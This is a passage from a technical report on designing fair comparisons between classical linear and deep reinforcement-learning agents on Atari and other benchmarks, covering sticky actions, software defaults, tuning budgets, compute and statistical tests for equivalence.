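To find out why the refit helped, Levine and colleagues also retrained the last layer with ordinary gradient steps, using batches of 32, 512 or 4,096 transitions. Larger batches brought the result closer to that of least squares, and at 4,096 the two were nearly equal. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a lot of data at once, which a deep agent can also do without a classical method. The experiment still suggests that DQN had learned better features than its own last layer was making use of.

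### Four combinations of features and learning rules

LS-DQN changes the rule for only one layer. A complete separation would take four agents, one for every combination of fixed or learned features with a classical or deep-agent learning rule. "Classical" here means updates such as Sarsa(λ), which learn from each step as it happens. A deep agent's rule adds devices such as replay and a target network, or PPO's clipped batch updates. Most of the agents discussed so far fit into this design:

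| | Classical rule | Deep agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST; tile-coded Sarsa; the 2048 tables | DQN and PPO without hidden layers, on control tasks |
| Learned features | The Sarsa(λ) network of Elfwing and colleagues; StreamQ; TD-Gammon | DQN, Rainbow, BTR and PPO |

Some agents don't fit in a single cell. LS-DQN learns its features with DQN's rule and refits its last layer with a classical rule. PPO with an object list starts from fixed features and learns more features from them. Random search over linear policies would need its own column because it uses neither kind of rule.

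All four combinations of features and rule need to be tested because the effect of the features may depend on the rule. Suppose that, with fixed features, the human-normalised score was 60% under a classical rule and 70% under a deep agent's rule, and that with learned features the scores were 65% and 150%. Learned features would then add 5 points under the classical rule and 80 under the deep agent's rule. A researcher who compared only the 60% agent with the 150% agent could not tell how much of the 90-point gap was due to the features.

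Most published Atari comparisons, including the one between Blob-PROST and DQN, have this weakness. The rough comparison of Blob-PROST with Elfwing and colleagues' network is an exception because both agents used Sarsa(λ). In that comparison, learned features had no consistent advantage.

On Atari, the important missing experiment is to train a linear agent on fixed features with a deep agent's learning rule, for example on Blob-PROST features with Rainbow's replay, multi-step rewards and target network. The linear DQN that failed on CartPole is a poor substitute because it received only raw readings. If the linear agent's score on Atari rose from 66% of human level to near Rainbow's 185%, the learning rule would account for most of Rainbow's lead. If the score stayed near 66%, the lead would depend on learned features.

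Running all four combinations on the sticky-action BRIDGE games would also show whether the effective horizon predicts when changing the features matters and when changing the learning rule does. If k is 1, a better learning rule should make little difference, and any large gap between agents should come from their features. The rule should matter more when k is 3 or more, because the agent has to carry information back through several moves.

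## Which game rules and inputs must both agents share?

Two agents that play Phoenix in different papers may be solving different problems. One paper may allow 18 joystick actions and another only eight, and the time limit may be five minutes or half an hour. Such settings can change scores a great deal, and several of them help one kind of agent more than the other.

### A player that ignores the screen

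The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and ALE starts every game in the same state. The same sequence of joystick moves therefore always produces the same game, so an agent can score well by finding one good sequence and repeating it.

Machado and colleagues tested an agent called the Brute that works this way. It stores its past games as a tree, with a new branch wherever it tried a different move after the same history. When a game ends, it works back from the last move to the first and updates

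value of a move = reward + value of the best known move that follows

The Brute scores moves it has never tried as minus infinity, so it chooses paths it has already tried over new ones. In the next game it follows the best path so far, making a random move less than 1% of the time to look for improvements. If one of those moves turns a 300-point game into a 340-point game, the Brute replays the 340-point game from then on. It uses the screen only to check which path it is on, and in a deterministic game the moves alone determine that. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, the Brute beat the best learning agent of the time on 45 of 55 games.

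Sticky actions take this advantage away. If the agent chooses action a, the game receives

Aₜ = a, with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁, with probability ς

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action that the game received on the frame before, and ς is normally 0.25. The draw happens on every frame, so a new action starts at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag.

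A delay that people cannot feel is enough to defeat memorisation. After ten changes of action, the chance that a replay has matched the original exactly is 0.75 to the power 10, or about 6%. After 50 changes it is less than one in a million. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST and DQN for 50 million frames, first without sticky actions and then with them:

| Game | The Brute | Linear agent | DQN |
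|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest score on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its Space Invaders score fell to 148, the same as random play. Machado and colleagues reasonably conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially, but sticky actions also hurt the linear agent somewhat more than DQN. The linear agent lost between 10% and 19% of its score on every game except Freeway, while DQN's largest loss was 11%, and this difference reversed their order on Space Invaders.

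### Other ways to add chance

One earlier remedy, used by Mnih and colleagues, was to start each game with a random number of idle steps, or "no-ops", up to 30. This gives about 30 different starts, but the game is still deterministic afterwards, so a Brute could memorise a sequence of actions for each start. In Freeway the idle steps have no effect. Another remedy, starting from positions in recorded human games, has the same weakness and requires someone to pick the positions. It also changes which scores are possible, because an agent that joins a game of Pong late cannot reach 21 points.

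Random frame skips make each action last for a random number of frames, for example two to four. They add chance throughout the game, but the agent cannot react while an action is running, and its new action always takes effect immediately. Another method replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones. This is harsh in Q\*bert, where one wrong hop sends the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent that has just hopped to the edge can switch to doing nothing, and the old action will almost certainly have stopped before the character lands.

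### Actions, lives and time

ALE can offer all 18 joystick actions or a reduced set without the duplicates. In Phoenix, for instance, left, up-left and down-left all do the same thing, and the reduced set has eight actions. Liang and colleagues found that their linear agent did slightly better against DQN's published scores when it had all 18. This is surprising because the linear agent has separate weights for every action and must learn about each duplicate from scratch, whereas DQN's actions share all the layers of the network but the last. Liang and colleagues suggest that duplicates may help exploration in some games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that the choice of set can also have a large effect on DQN. Since nobody can say in advance which agent a given set will favour, both agents should use the same set.

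Ending a training episode at each lost life changes what the agent learns about dying. Suppose an agent loses a life when it could still expect 10 more discounted points from its remaining lives. If the episode continues, the update includes those 10 points. If the episode ends there, the update counts future points as zero, so the agent learns to avoid death more strongly. This helps when survival matters most, but Machado and colleagues cite later work in which it lowered scores. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because the number of lives is game-specific information. If only one of the two agents receives that information, it has extra help.

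Longer time limits favour agents that stay alive. An agent that always dies in the fourth minute gains nothing when the limit rises from five minutes to ALE's current half hour (108,000 frames). *AtariBench* restarts any game that ends early, so that every model plays for its full 30 seconds. Without these restarts, scores depended heavily on how cautious the prompt's wording made a model.

A few games do not start until the player presses a button. In Breakout and Tennis, the screen stays frozen until then and the episode never ends by itself, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* guide. Some software presses the button automatically after a reset. In Tennis, where an agent can avoid losing by never serving, this would force at least the opening serve, so this setting too should be the same for both agents.

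Frame skip sets how quickly an agent can react. Machado and colleagues used five frames per action for both agents in the 60-game re-run, after preliminary tests in which the linear agent's best value varied from game to game. A shorter skip allows finer control but puts more decisions between an action and its reward. Because designers may reasonably choose an agent's reaction speed, they advise measuring training in frames, including skipped ones. Two agents with different frame skips then at least train on the same amount of play.

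### Rewards and inputs

DQN clips rewards, so every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. This lets the same step size work in games with very different scoring. But it also gives a 1-point target the same reward as a 1,000-point one, so hitting two of the small targets earns more than hitting one of the large ones. Clipping therefore tends to hurt performance in games where a few rare rewards are worth far more than the rest. The linear agents of 2013 instead divided each reward by the size of the first one they received, which preserves the proportions.

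Both methods use only the rewards that every agent receives, so each agent can keep its own method as long as the final score is in raw points. Extra rewards that a person writes for a particular game, such as rewards for good tile arrangements in 2048, add outside knowledge, so either both agents should have them or neither should.

Agents usually learn to maximise discounted rewards, but researchers score them on the undiscounted total. Machado and colleagues note that agents generally score better when trained with discounting. Castro recommends reporting the discount factors used for training and scoring, and using the same scoring factor for all agents.

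Giving both agents the same input can still be unfair. DQN's small grey screens, for example, lack the colours that Blob-PROST depends on. It is fairer to give both agents the full colour screen and count any shrinking or blob detection as part of the agent.

Many Atari games draw some objects only on every other frame, so an agent that sees single frames may miss them. In the re-run, the linear agent averaged the colours of two successive frames, while DQN took the higher value of each pixel. Averaging significantly improved the linear agent's scores in most games. ALE leaves averaging off by default, so running Blob-PROST with standard settings would test a weaker agent.

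The console's memory and lists of objects are a different matter. An agent that receives either one needs an opponent with the same input.

### When to take the score

An agent's score also depends on when the researcher measures it. Centipede, where the linear agent's average collapsed in the second half of training, is an extreme case. These figures come from Machado and colleagues' four checkpoints, with straight lines drawn between them for the average over training:

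| Scoring rule | Linear agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 15,600 | 3,075 |
| Average from 10 to 200 million frames | about 10,400 | about 2,600 |
| Last 100 games of training | 1,189 | 2,839 |

The linear agent wins by a factor of five at its best checkpoint and by a factor of four on average, but loses by more than half at the end. The average is closely related to the area under the learning curve, which some researchers report. It favors agents that learn early, but it cannot distinguish an agent that improved steadily from one that did well and then declined sharply.

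Averaging over runs can also hide a collapse. Liang and colleagues plotted 24 runs of their linear agent in Up 'n Down, a driving game. Many runs improved steadily, then suddenly plunged and never recovered. Most of the 24 had at some point scored far above the reported average. In the later re-run, the linear agent's average in this game rose from 11,515 points at 100 million frames to 15,400 at 200 million. The standard deviation between runs was 14,865, almost as large as the average, so the rise is weak evidence of progress.

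The scoring rule can also change which of two modern deep agents wins. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) compares PPO with two versions of an agent that adds tree search, on 57 games with sticky actions. When the score was the average over all of training, one version beat PPO on 27 games and lost on 30. When the same runs were scored on the last 100 recorded points, that version won on 34 games, lost on 22 and tied on one.

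Choosing the best checkpoint hides instability and tends to select a lucky measurement, so the chosen policy needs to be tested again on new games. Selecting checkpoints this way is still common, according to *Deep Double Q-learning*, which instead averages the final three evaluations. Another option is to freeze the policy after training and test it separately, as Bellemare and colleagues did in 2013. This suits a program that will stop learning before anyone uses it, but bad play during training then doesn't lower the agent's score.

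Machado and colleagues prefer to score agents by their average over the last 100 training games, measured at several points in training. Agents must therefore play well while they are still learning and exploring, and a late collapse in performance lowers their score. The rate of random moves also affects the score directly, and in the re-run both agents moved at random 1% of the time. A claim that one agent matches another should rest mainly on the end-of-training score, with the earlier scores reported beside it so readers can see whether the match depends on when training stopped.

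### DQN's 2015 evaluation

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN every 4 million frames, which allows up to 50 tests in a run. They kept the weights that did best and reported results from 30 games played with them. Liang and colleagues found three main faults in this evaluation.

DeepMind trained DQN only once per game, so its standard deviation measured how much the score varied when one trained policy played repeatedly, not how much the result would vary if DQN were trained again. Reporting results from the best weights could conceal a later collapse in performance. The reduced action set and the lost-life signal also gave DQN information about each game, although the test was supposed to measure general ability.

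Liang and colleagues still copied some of these rules, because they had to compare their agent with DQN's published scores:

| | DQN, 2015 | Linear agent, 2015 | Both agents, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per game | 1 | 24 | 24 linear, 5 DQN |
| Policy scored | best during training | final | last 100 training games |
| Actions | reduced set | reduced set | all 18 |
| Lost life ends a training episode | yes | no | no |
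| Source of chance | no-ops | no-ops | sticky actions |
| Frames per action | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The rules Liang and colleagues did not copy mostly favoured DQN, so the published comparison probably understated how close the two agents were. They also published scores for their linear agent with all 18 actions and asked other researchers to use those in future comparisons.

### Settings as parts of a mathematical problem

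Castro, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that papers should state how their settings correspond to the mathematical problem the algorithm is meant to solve. Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions, probabilities for the starting state, a reward function, and probabilities for moving from one state to the next. ALE's options can change all five. For example, no-ops change the starting states, and clipping changes the rewards.

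The word "state" is ambiguous. In a Markov decision process, the state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. A single Atari screen lacks some of this information because it shows no movement, so Castro describes ALE as a *partially observable* process, in which the agent sees only part of the true state. Stacking several screens can compensate for this. In his tests on five games, with five runs each, changing the number of stacked screens or the frame skip had a large effect on DQN.

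Blob-PROST's two screens are enough to work out an object's velocity, but DQN's four could also reveal acceleration. If DQN outscores Blob-PROST on a game in which objects speed up or curve, the cause may be the extra screens rather than the learned features. Giving Blob-PROST offsets from two more past screens would test that.

Castro goes further and wants researchers to pay less attention to overall rankings and more to results in each game. He shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change with the games in the sample. His case for precise reporting is strong, but reporting alone does not make results comparable. If two papers disclose that only one of them used the lost-life signal, readers know not to compare the scores, but somebody still has to run both agents under the same rules.

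### What the software does by default

Common defaults would solve much of the problem, but popular software packages disagree. The Farama Foundation maintains ALE and Gymnasium, a widely used interface to it. ALE's latest package, *ale-py 0.12.1* by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2026), came out in August 2026, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) date version 1.3.0 to April. The defaults below come from the Environments guide, the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* and the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running many games at once:

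| Software | Stickiness | Lost life ends episode | Rewards clipped | Frames per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, games labelled v5 | 0.25 | no | no | 4 |
| ALE, games labelled NoFrameskip-v4 | 0 | no | no | 1 |
| ALE, interface for many games at once | 0 | no | yes | 4 |
| Gymnasium preprocessing | depends on game label | no | no | 4 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 0 | yes | yes | 4 |
| EnvPool | 0 | no | no | 4 |

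The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to keep the stickiness at 0.25, but its interface for running many games at once sets it to zero by default. The Stable-Baselines3 defaults give rules much like DQN's in 2015, with no-ops as the only source of randomness. The Stable-Baselines3 wrapper repeats each action for four frames, and so do the v5 games, so using them together would hold every action for 16 frames. The developers warn users to pair the wrapper only with the NoFrameskip games. All of these tools use the reduced action set by default.

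Naming the game label in a paper is not enough, because two papers can use the same label and still test their agents on slightly different games. Older Farama Foundation documentation lists v5 games with five frames per action and all 18 actions, the same as in the re-run. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), version 0.7.4 changed both settings in February 2022 to match common practice since DQN, without changing the label. That version also fixed an error in how Chopper Command signalled the end of a game, and version 0.6.0 had fixed a similar problem in Q\*bert.

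### Settings to fix and report

The values below mostly follow Machado and colleagues' rules. Other values can be fair if both agents use the same ones, except where the table allows them to differ.

| Setting | What it changes | What to fix and report |
|---|---|---|
| Source of chance | transitions | sticky actions at 0.25, in training and testing |
| Action set | actions | all 18 for both agents |
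| End of an episode | transitions | game over only, with no lost-life signal |
| Time limit | how many points are possible | the same number of frames per game |
| Start of a game | starting states | the same no-ops and automatic button presses |
| Frame skip | states and reaction speed | the same value, or each agent's own, with training counted in frames |
| Input | what the agent observes | the same source for both; report colour, resolution, frame averaging and number of past screens |
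| Rewards | the goal in training | no game-specific extras for one side; report any clipping |
| Discount factor | the goal in training | each agent's training value; undiscounted points for the final score |
| Time of scoring | which policy counts | last 100 training games, at checkpoints chosen in advance |
| Software | possibly any of the above | package versions, game label and every changed default |

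## How much data, tuning and computing should each side get?

The ranking of two agents can reverse when their budgets change, as it did for the linear agent and DQN on many Atari games between 10 million and 200 million frames. A budget consists of experience (the amount of play an agent learns from), tuning (the search for good settings) and computing. Two agents with equal experience can still differ greatly in tuning and computing.

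### Two hours of Atari

In 2020 Kaiser and colleagues published SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of each game and practises in that model. They gave it only 100,000 decisions per game (400,000 frames, or about two hours of play). Their test covered 26 games and became a standard benchmark, Atari 100k. Rainbow seemed to need far more play than SimPLe to reach the same scores.

But Rainbow's designers had chosen its settings for 200 million frames, and such settings can work very badly in short training. The 2015 DQN, for example, began with entirely random moves and gradually reduced their share over a million frames, so after 400,000 frames it would still have been choosing most of its moves at random. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, two of whom had worked on Rainbow, retuned it for 100,000 decisions without adding anything new. The retuned version beat SimPLe, so SimPLe's original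 lead was weak evidence of which algorithm learned faster.

Later researchers took the retuned Rainbow as the agent to beat, on the assumption that the best design for long training would also be best for short training. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, tested that assumption on seven relatives of DQN. One was the dueling network of 2016, which estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds, then combines the two. Like Rainbow, three newer agents (C51, QR-DQN and IQN) predict the range of possible returns, an approach that had done best in long training. These are the human-normalised scores after 100,000 decisions:

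| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% | 2.7% |
| Dueling network | 23.0% | 29.2% | 7.6% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% | 2.7% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% | 1.9% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |

The dueling network's median was more than twice any other agent's, although Double DQN and C51 had slightly higher means. This matters for judging DrQ, a 2021 agent that trains a dueling network on slightly altered copies of each screen. Its designers reported a gain of 82% over the retuned Rainbow but did not compare it with a plain dueling network. Korkmaz found that DrQ's gain over the plain network was only 11%, and the plain network scored 15% higher than a later re-implementation of DrQ.

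Korkmaz gave the older agents DrQ's settings, which its designers had chosen for a dueling network. C51 or IQN might have done better with settings tuned for them. The results are good evidence that a ranking from long training need not hold after two hours of play, but weaker evidence that the dueling network is the best of the seven.

Korkmaz also gives a mathematical reason why rankings can reverse, and it applies to linear agents. An existing theorem puts the worst-case regret (the reward lost while learning) at roughly

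regret ≈ d√K + √d × I × K

where K is the number of games played, d is the number of features and I measures how badly the features fit the true values. Constants, logarithmic factors and the length of a game are left out. Compare a small feature set, with d = 25 and I = 0.1, and a large one, with d = 100 and I = 0.01. After 10,000 games the formula gives 7,500 for the small set and 11,000 for the large one. After a million games it gives 525,000 and 200,000. The small set has less to learn, but its errors cost something in every game, so it eventually falls behind. As a worst-case bound, the formula shows that a reversal is possible, without predicting when one will happen in a particular game.

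A comparison should therefore score both agents after several different amounts of experience and, if possible, retune both for each amount. It should also count the experience used for tuning. If an agent learns a game in 100,000 decisions after 200 tuning trials of the same length, the tuning alone took 20 million decisions, or about 15 days of play at 15 decisions a second.

### 200 trials against 10

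Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the step size. The inventors of a new agent usually spend weeks tuning its hyperparameters and may run the older agent with its defaults. The new agent will then probably score higher, even if the two are equally good.

Suppose each tuning trial trains an agent once with randomly chosen settings, and that for both agents the scores follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. One team runs 10 trials, the other runs 200, and each reports its best score. On average, the best of 10 draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is 2.75 above it:

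10 trials: 100 + 1.54 × 20 ≈ 131

200 trials: 100 + 2.75 × 20 = 155

The second team reports a lead of 24 points for an agent that is no better. The size of that lead depends on the bell curve, but the second team would probably lead whatever the shape of the distribution. If all 210 scores come from the same distribution, the second team has the highest with probability 200 ÷ 210, or about 95%.

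How much of this lead survives a retest depends on why the scores varied. Good settings will do well again, but a lucky random seed (the number that starts a run's random choices) will not. If each team retrains its winner with fresh seeds, the expected scores are:

| Source of the variation | Best of 10, retested | Best of 200, retested |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only | 131 | 155 |
| Half settings, half luck | 115 | 127 |
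| Luck only | 100 | 100 |

Retesting each team's best settings on fresh seeds removes the luck from their scores, but a team that ran 200 trials still has an advantage over one that ran 10. Both teams therefore need the same number of trials. If the team with 200 trials kept all its scores, it can correct the comparison by repeatedly drawing 10 of them at random and recording the best. The average of these best scores estimates what the team would have found in 10 trials, though the winning settings still need to be retested.

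A real agent gained about as much from tuning. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a simulated ant's expected success rate in a maze rose from 65% after one tuning evaluation to 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. Tuning does not explain the agent's lead over its rivals here, because the best rival reached only 53% after tuning for the same task.

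### What tuning does to a ranking

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) varied the settings of DQN, PPO and SAC on small games and simulated robots. Almost every setting affected performance. As in the example, tuning also overfitted to the random seeds. On Acrobot, the best settings from one search method did more than four times worse on new seeds than on the seeds used for tuning.

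A tuning comparison should account for the search method as well as the number of trials, because some methods are much better than others. Eimer and colleagues compared automatic search with the published settings of an agent for Procgen games, which its designers had tuned using 810 runs. An automatic method that abandons weak settings early ranked slightly ahead of the published settings on three games, using computing equivalent to 16 full runs. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving both sides the same tuning budget and running the final test on seeds not used for tuning. Using the same search method for both sides would make the comparison even fairer.

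Much larger experiments now exist for learning from recorded play. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) aimed for 200 trials of each of ten algorithms on up to 114 sets of recordings, using nearly a million GPU hours. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases. On control tasks, most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

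One of the simplest methods in the study did best on Atari. It copies the actions in the best recorded games and ignores the rest. Plain copying came second. Earlier studies had often ranked copying near the bottom, but Omi and colleagues found it much more competitive after tuning, which shows that a simple baseline can look worse than it is when nobody tunes it. These agents never played during training, so the trial counts may not carry over to agents that explore for themselves.

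Simple methods usually have fewer settings. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) lists 3 for Q-learning, 16 for DQN, 25 for Rainbow and 34 for Agent57. Trying three values of each setting in every combination takes 27 trials for Q-learning and about 43 million for DQN. These counts omit the design of the network, though, and someone also has to choose the number and size of the tiles for a linear agent with tile coding.

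Adkins and colleagues measure an agent's sensitivity, which is how much it depends on separate tuning for each game. They rescale the scores, average the best score on each game, and subtract the best average that any single combination of settings achieves. Suppose one combination scores 0.9 on the first game and 0.3 on the second, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each game gives an average of 0.85 and the better single combination averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

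They applied this to PPO and six common modifications on five walking tasks, with 625 combinations of settings and 200 runs of each. No modification both raised the score and lowered the sensitivity. Three of them rescale PPO's estimates of how good an action was. These three raised both the score and the sensitivity, so part of their benefit depended on tuning for each task.

One remedy is to make each agent use the same combination of hyperparameters on every task, as Patterson and colleagues did when tile coding beat DQN on six small tasks. Their DeepQ agent had looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but with a single combination it did worse than random play on Lunar Lander and Cliff World. Tuning on only two of the six tasks made the ranking very unstable, even with 100 runs of every combination. Atari rankings may be unstable for the same reason, since researchers often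 tune on about five games and test on the rest.

Jordan and colleagues go further and rule out separate tuning. They require each algorithm to include a rule for setting its own hyperparameters, even if that rule just draws them at random from a stated range. The score then reflects how hard the algorithm is to use. This suits someone who will run an agent once on a new problem, but it gives little indication of what the agent can achieve after careful tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the middle position that every algorithm should get a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily with identical settings.

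When one agent is much faster, giving both the same number of trials gives the faster one less computing time. Patterson and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for tile coding, 50% more than for the deep agents. Because tile coding's runs were ten times faster, one pass through its combinations took 2.4 hours, compared with 16 hours for a deep agent. With equal processor time, tile coding could have had 480 combinations. A paper should report both the trials and the hours. *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) is a useful example of how to report the trials. It lists the range of settings, the number of combinations and the final choice for each method, including a linear agent and a neural network.

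### A generic method against specialised ones

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how to test a neglected baseline. In imperfect-information games such as poker, players cannot see the full state of the game. Many researchers believed that generic methods such as PPO fail in these games, and they developed specialised deep agents from table-based algorithms with mathematical guarantees. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that nobody had tuned the generic methods properly.

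They compared three generic methods with four specialised ones on five games, including liar's dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. The main score was exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent could win against the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses every game to such an opponent, while one that chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability has zero exploitability.

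The researchers tested 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, with three seeds and 10 million steps for each. They then retrained the best five combinations with 10 new seeds. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs took more than 345,000 processor hours, or about 39 years on a single processor. The generic methods did best overall. Two of the specialised methods matched or came close to them in some games, and the other two were mostly far behind.

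Because Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result, they published every run so that others could check whether they had favoured their own side. They also note that four of the five games are much alike, that their search stayed near the default settings, and that longer training might have changed the outcome. The starting values for the setting that keeps play varied also helped the generic methods. All three started from a value that had already worked in such games, while the specialised methods mostly kept their software's defaults.

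All seven methods used neural networks, so the result is not direct evidence about tabular or linear agents. The same design would work for them, but with 50 combinations, three seeds and five development games, each agent would need 750 tuning runs. If each run took about 12 hours, as BTR does for 200 million frames, tuning one agent would take about a year on one desktop PC. Researchers could save time by tuning on shorter runs, but the best settings for those may differ from the best settings for full runs, as Rainbow's history shows.

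### Frames, hours and money

The choice of what to hold equal can decide the winner:

| What both sides get | Who tends to benefit |
|---|---|
| The same number of frames | agents that do a lot of computing per frame, such as deep agents with replay or search |
| The same hours on one ordinary processor | linear and table-based agents |
| The same hours on any hardware | agents that suit graphics chips or spread over many machines |
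| The same energy or money | agents that need little computing per frame, depending on hardware and prices |

At the speeds Liang and colleagues measured in 2015, the linear agent could play at least 24 million frames a day on a desktop processor, and DQN could play 1.7 million. With a graphics chip, DQN could play about 28 million, slightly more than the linear agent on its slowest game. If the machine with the chip cost three times as much per hour, the price of a day on the processor would buy DQN about 9.5 million frames, and the linear agent would again be ahead.

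Giving both sides the same number of frames is the right rule when experience is scarce, as it is for a robot. In the game 2048, where practice games take almost no computing, that rule would have removed the lookup tables' main advantage, their speed. Giving both sides equal hours without limiting hardware mostly favors the team with more machines. Since no single rule suits every purpose, researchers should plot scores against both frames and computing used, and name the hardware. The computing total should include tuning, which often takes far more than the final runs. Adkins and colleagues' study of PPO took about four and a half years of GPU time.

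### A game that does not wait

In ordinary Atari tests, the game pauses while the agent computes, so an agent could take a minute over each move without losing points. In *Physical Atari* (2026), Javed, Modayil and colleagues built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. The game runs at 60 frames a second without waiting for the agent. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

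Showing a frame, photographing it and moving the joystick takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, not counting the time a network needs to choose an action. The deep agent in the tests received 30 camera images a second and chose a new action after every other image, which left it 67 milliseconds per decision. It sent each action to the robot before learning, so that learning would not delay the move. It learned to some degree on all six games, in runs of five and a half hours that totaled about 145 hours without human help.

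Under a time limit like this, an agent's computing speed affects its score. A larger network or a deeper search may choose better moves, but the ball has moved by the time the agent acts. The limit should help linear agents, since on a desktop processor in 2015 the Blob-PROST agent could run as fast as the console and DQN could not. The camera may hurt them, however, because Blob-PROST relies on exact colours, and the glare and noise in a photographed screen could break one blob into many. No linear agent has yet been tested on the robot.

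Both agents would also need to use the same robot, because differences between two robots of the same design could alone make their scores differ. When Javed and colleagues moved trained policies to a second robot of the same design, scores fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

### Counting human effort

Human work is the hardest part of a budget to count. The work on Blob-PROST went into designing features, while the developer of the 2048 network worked on rewards, practice positions and 200 tuning sweeps. Deep agents also depend on other people's years of work on network design, and nobody has recorded the hours. Researchers can't count all of this effort, but there are three practical ways to count it in part.

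The simplest approach is to count every design that a team tested and rejected as a tuning trial. A team that tries six feature sets on a game and reports the best has made six attempts, just as if it had tried six step sizes. The same applies to networks, reward schemes and collections of practice positions. The fairest test then uses games that the team did not use to make these choices.

Researchers can also separate work done once from work that each new game requires. The Blob-PROST features took a lot of thought to design, but the same features were used on 60 games. Hand-made positions with large tiles are useful only in 2048. The per-game work is what matters to someone with a new game, and a paper could state how many hours and what expertise it requires.

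Finally, two teams of similar experience could receive an unfamiliar game and a fixed allowance, say 40 working hours and 100 processor hours each. One team would build a classical agent and the other a deep one, and each could divide its time between features, rewards and tuning as it liked. The result would depend on the teams' skill, so the test would need several teams on each side. But it would measure how good an agent people can build with a given amount of work, which the published Atari comparisons leave out.

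## How many runs and which statistics can show a match?

To show that two agents match, a study needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that still counts as a match, and enough runs to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Accepting that result as a match would also reward small studies, since fewer runs make a significant difference harder to find.

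### Five runs of Seaquest

In the 60-game re-run, the linear agent and DQN had similar average scores on Seaquest but very different ones on Beam Rider. The table shows the averages that Machado and colleagues report after 200 million frames, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Game | Linear agent, 24 runs | DQN, 5 runs | DQN's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
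|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,403 (302) | 1,486 (741) | 83 | −830 to 995 |
| Beam Rider | 2,232 (471) | 5,701 (363) | 3,469 | 3,025 to 3,912 |

The interval depends on the standard error, which measures how far the observed lead would typically fall from the true one. For Seaquest it is

√(302² ÷ 24 + 741² ÷ 5) ≈ 337 points

and almost all of it comes from DQN. Welch's method, which allows the two agents to have different spreads, then multiplies the standard error by about 2.7. With many runs the multiplier would be about 2, but five runs give only a rough idea of DQN's spread.

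The Seaquest results are therefore compatible both with DQN scoring less than half as much as the linear agent and with it scoring 70% more. On Beam Rider, five DQN runs were plenty because the gap between the agents' scores is much larger than the spread across runs.

### Testing for a match

Drug regulators faced the same problem with generic medicines, whose makers have to show that the copy acts like the original. The standard answer is a pair of one-sided tests. Applied to Seaquest, one test tries to reject the possibility that DQN is worse than the linear agent by the margin or more. The other tries to reject the possibility that DQN is better by the margin or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the agents match. An equivalent rule is that the 90% interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.)

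With a margin of 10% of DQN's score, or 149 points, the Seaquest comparison is undecided. The 90% interval for the difference in scores runs from about −620 to 790. It extends far beyond the margin in both directions but includes zero, so we can't conclude that the scores match or that they differ.

An interval that excludes zero can also show a match. If it ran from 20 to 100 points, DQN would almost certainly be better, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin.

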